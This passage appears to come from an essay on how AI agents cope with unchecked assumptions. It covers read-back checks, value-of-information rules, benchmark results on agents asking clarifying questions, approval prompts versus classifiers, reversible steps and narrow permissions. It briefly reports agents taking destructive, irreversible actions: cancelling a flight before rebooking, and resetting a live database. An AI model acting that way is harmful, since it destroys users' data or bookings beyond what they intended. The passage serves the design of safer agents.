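The agent also has to check after it acts to catch silent failures. *ACCORD* points out that software may return a success code without showing the resulting state. Reading back means fetching that state separately after every write and comparing it with what the plan expects before taking any step that depends on it. Shakey did this in Fikes's example when it detected that it had not touched the box it was driving towards.

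Reading files back is a useful check only if a failed write would give a different result. Listing /media/backup after the copy doesn't show whether the photographs reached the disk, because they appear under that path whether or not the disk is mounted. The agent has to find out from the operating system which disk holds the files. Even then, opening the copies may not prove that they are on the disk, because the operating system can supply recently written files from memory.

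A suitable reading can also reveal failures whose cause the agent has never thought of. If the files are not on the backup disk, the agent can postpone the deletion without knowing whether the disk was never mounted, the cable came loose or another program changed the path. The agent has to read the disk between copying and deleting, because a reading after the deletion would only confirm the loss.

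### Which checks are worth making

Most plans depend on more conditions than an agent can afford to check. As a simple rule, a check is worth making if

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the condition is false, L is the loss that the check would avoid in that case, and c is the cost of the check. This is a special case of the value of information, an idea for which Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, cite work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

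Suppose that losing the photographs would cost the user $400, and that the backup agent estimates the other figures as follows:

| Check | p | L | p × L | c | Worth making? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there room on the disk? | 8% | $0.05 | $0.004 | $0.01 | No |
| Is the disk mounted? | 2% | $400 | $8 | $0.01 | Yes |
| Is every copied photograph identical to the original? | 0.01% | $400 | $0.04 | $1 | No |
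| Is this the folder the user meant? (ask the user) | 1% | $400 | $4 | $2 | Yes |

A full disk is the most likely problem, but the copying program will report it anyway, so checking in advance saves only a few cents of wasted copying. An unmounted disk is less likely but much more important to check for, because nothing else will stop the deletion. If a check detects only some of the cases where the condition is false, the left side of the rule has to be multiplied by that share. Listing the path detects none of them, so the share is zero and the check is useless however much is at stake.

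The agent often does not know p, but it may not need an exact figure. Dividing c by L gives the probability above which the check is worth making. For the mounted disk this is 1 in 40,000, and almost any honest estimate of p will be higher. For the question about the folder it is 1 in 200, and the agent might be unable to tell whether p is above or below that, especially if its record of past failures leaves out the silent ones.

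The rule also assumes that the condition stays the same after the check. Suppose the copy takes an hour, and there is a 0.5% chance that the disk comes loose during that time. If the agent checks only before copying, it still faces an expected loss of 0.5% × $400 = $2. Checking after the copy which disk holds the files covers both risks, which together amount to about $10. Much less can go wrong in the few seconds between that check and the deletion.

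The table has no row for a condition the agent has never thought of. Adding rows also takes time, which is why Dennett's robot R2D1 failed. This is another reason to check the outcome of a step, because one reading can replace many rows.

### Asking the user

An agent cannot look up whether the user wanted to keep last summer's pictures on the laptop. Only the user can answer that, and asking takes some time and patience.

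Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents know when to ask. They took 300 programming and database tasks and introduced three to five gaps into each, such as a missing value or two instructions that conflict. The agents could put questions to a simulated person. The table shows the results for three models on the database tasks, where success means solving the task in at least one of three attempts:

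| | Success with full information | Success when the agent has to ask | Gaps resolved by asking | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

GPT-5.4 asked about too few of the gaps, while nearly two thirds of Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions were irrelevant. On the programming tasks, no model succeeded more than 9.4% of the time when it had to ask. The test is strict, because an agent that misses one gap fails the whole task.

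Many gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work, so asking everything at the start would not have solved the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it had access to the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

Waiting too long to ask also makes an agent less likely to succeed. Gulati and colleagues left information out of the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it after a set share of the work. On one benchmark, agents that never received missing information about the goal succeeded 40% of the time. Those that received it after 10% of the work succeeded 78% of the time, and those that received it after 30% succeeded 50% of the time. By 70%, it no longer helped. Information about which data to use still helped slightly halfway through. Late answers are worth less because steps based on a wrong goal are wasted. If C is the share of the agent's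 actions so far that depended on the missing information, an answer is worth at most 1 − C times its value at the start. An agent should therefore settle the goal before it begins and ask about details as they come up.

The agents did not follow this pattern when Gulati and colleagues let them decide for themselves. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, on average not until 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average not until halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All the tasks had something missing, so asking in half of them is not obviously too much, although Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". *LHAW* (2026), the source of the tasks, has better evidence on whether agents ask too much or too little. A language model acting as judge found that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of the trials in which it asked questions, and that Gemini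 models asked too little in 31% of the trials in which they asked questions.

Telling an agent to ask clarifying questions is not enough, according to *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026). The models in that study either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Extra questions can also do harm by adding irrelevant material to what the agent has to read (*Asking What Matters*, 2026). Training seems to work better. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask in 84% of all cases.

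Asking for approval of every command is a weaker safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of such requests. This alone does not show carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless. But the software vendor Hyrax describes a test in which people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while an automatic classifier stopped 937. Anthropic was making the case for that classifier, so it had an interest in the comparison. The share that people stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans they see, which suggests that people read a plan more carefully than a single command. Asking for approval of the whole plan once may therefore work better than asking about each step.

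### Making mistakes less costly

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that had to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. Some cancelled first and then found no suitable seat, which left the traveller without a flight. The benchmark contains 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, and the agent should carry out only one task in each pair. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

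In the flight example, the agent could have protected the traveller by booking the new seat before cancelling the old one. If the booking had failed, the traveller would still have had the old seat. Similarly, the backup agent could move the photographs to a holding folder and delete them after a month. Reversible steps like these limit the loss from any cause, including those nobody thought to check for.

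Suppose there is a 1% chance that an unforeseen problem has spoiled the copy. If the agent deletes the photographs immediately, the expected loss is 1% × $400 = $4. If it keeps them for a month, and there is a 90% chance that someone notices the problem in that time, the expected loss falls to $0.40. If the extra storage costs $1, the $3.60 reduction in expected loss justifies it.

Undoing a step also relies on background assumptions. Somebody must notice the problem in time, and no other program must empty the holding folder early. If the folder is on the same drive as the only surviving copy, one drive failure will destroy both. Some steps, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. The Verify-Backtrack Loop does not help here, because returning to an earlier goal changes the plan without reversing actions already taken.

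Backups protect against a wider range of mistakes, but only if the agent can't alter or delete them. If an agent can delete both a database and its backups, one false belief can lead it to delete both. Keeping backups separate takes storage and regular work, and after a recovery the user still loses any changes made since the last backup.

Narrow permissions limit harm even if nobody predicted its cause. If Claude Opus 5 had connected to the live database through a read-only account, the reset would have failed, whether the agent had mistaken the database for a temporary one or misunderstood the command. A classifier, by contrast, has to identify each dangerous command, and the one in Anthropic's test missed 116.

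Permissions can also make a silent failure visible. An administrator can make the underlying directory at /media/backup unwritable, so that an agent without administrator rights gets an error if it tries to copy files there while the disk is not mounted. When the disk is mounted, it covers this directory and the copy works as usual.

Limiting what an agent can do can make it less convenient to use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes, which isolate an agent's tools from the rest of the computer, as safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability. If the agent instead requests approval for every command, the user cannot start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out. Permissions also cannot prevent damage done with access that the task requires. The backup agent needs permission to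 delete the photographs, so if the copy is in the wrong place, only a check or a delay can save them.

### Which assumptions each remedy reaches

The remedies differ most in how well they deal with assumptions that the agent has never thought of:

| Remedy | Accepted on purpose | Doubted | Never thought of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels and PLANEX | Yes, if it is in the model and a sensor detects the change | Yes, on the same terms, but without regard to how likely it is | No |
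| FLUX | Yes, once a failure is noticed | Yes, with likelier faults first | No |
| *ACCORD* | Yes, by looking it up | Yes, by looking it up | Sometimes, if the second model thinks of it |
| Verify-Backtrack Loop | Yes, if the record or an error reveals the problem | Yes, on the same terms | Sometimes, if an error points to it |
| Reading back | Yes, if it affects the result that the agent reads | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, on the same terms |
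| Checks chosen by p × L > c | Yes, if the agent still estimates the risk | Yes | No |
| Asking the user | Yes, if the user knows the answer | Yes, if the user knows the answer | Only if the user brings it up |
| Reversible steps and backups | Yes, if someone notices in time | Yes, if someone notices in time | Yes, if someone notices in time |
| Narrow permissions | Yes, for harm outside what the task requires | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, on the same terms |
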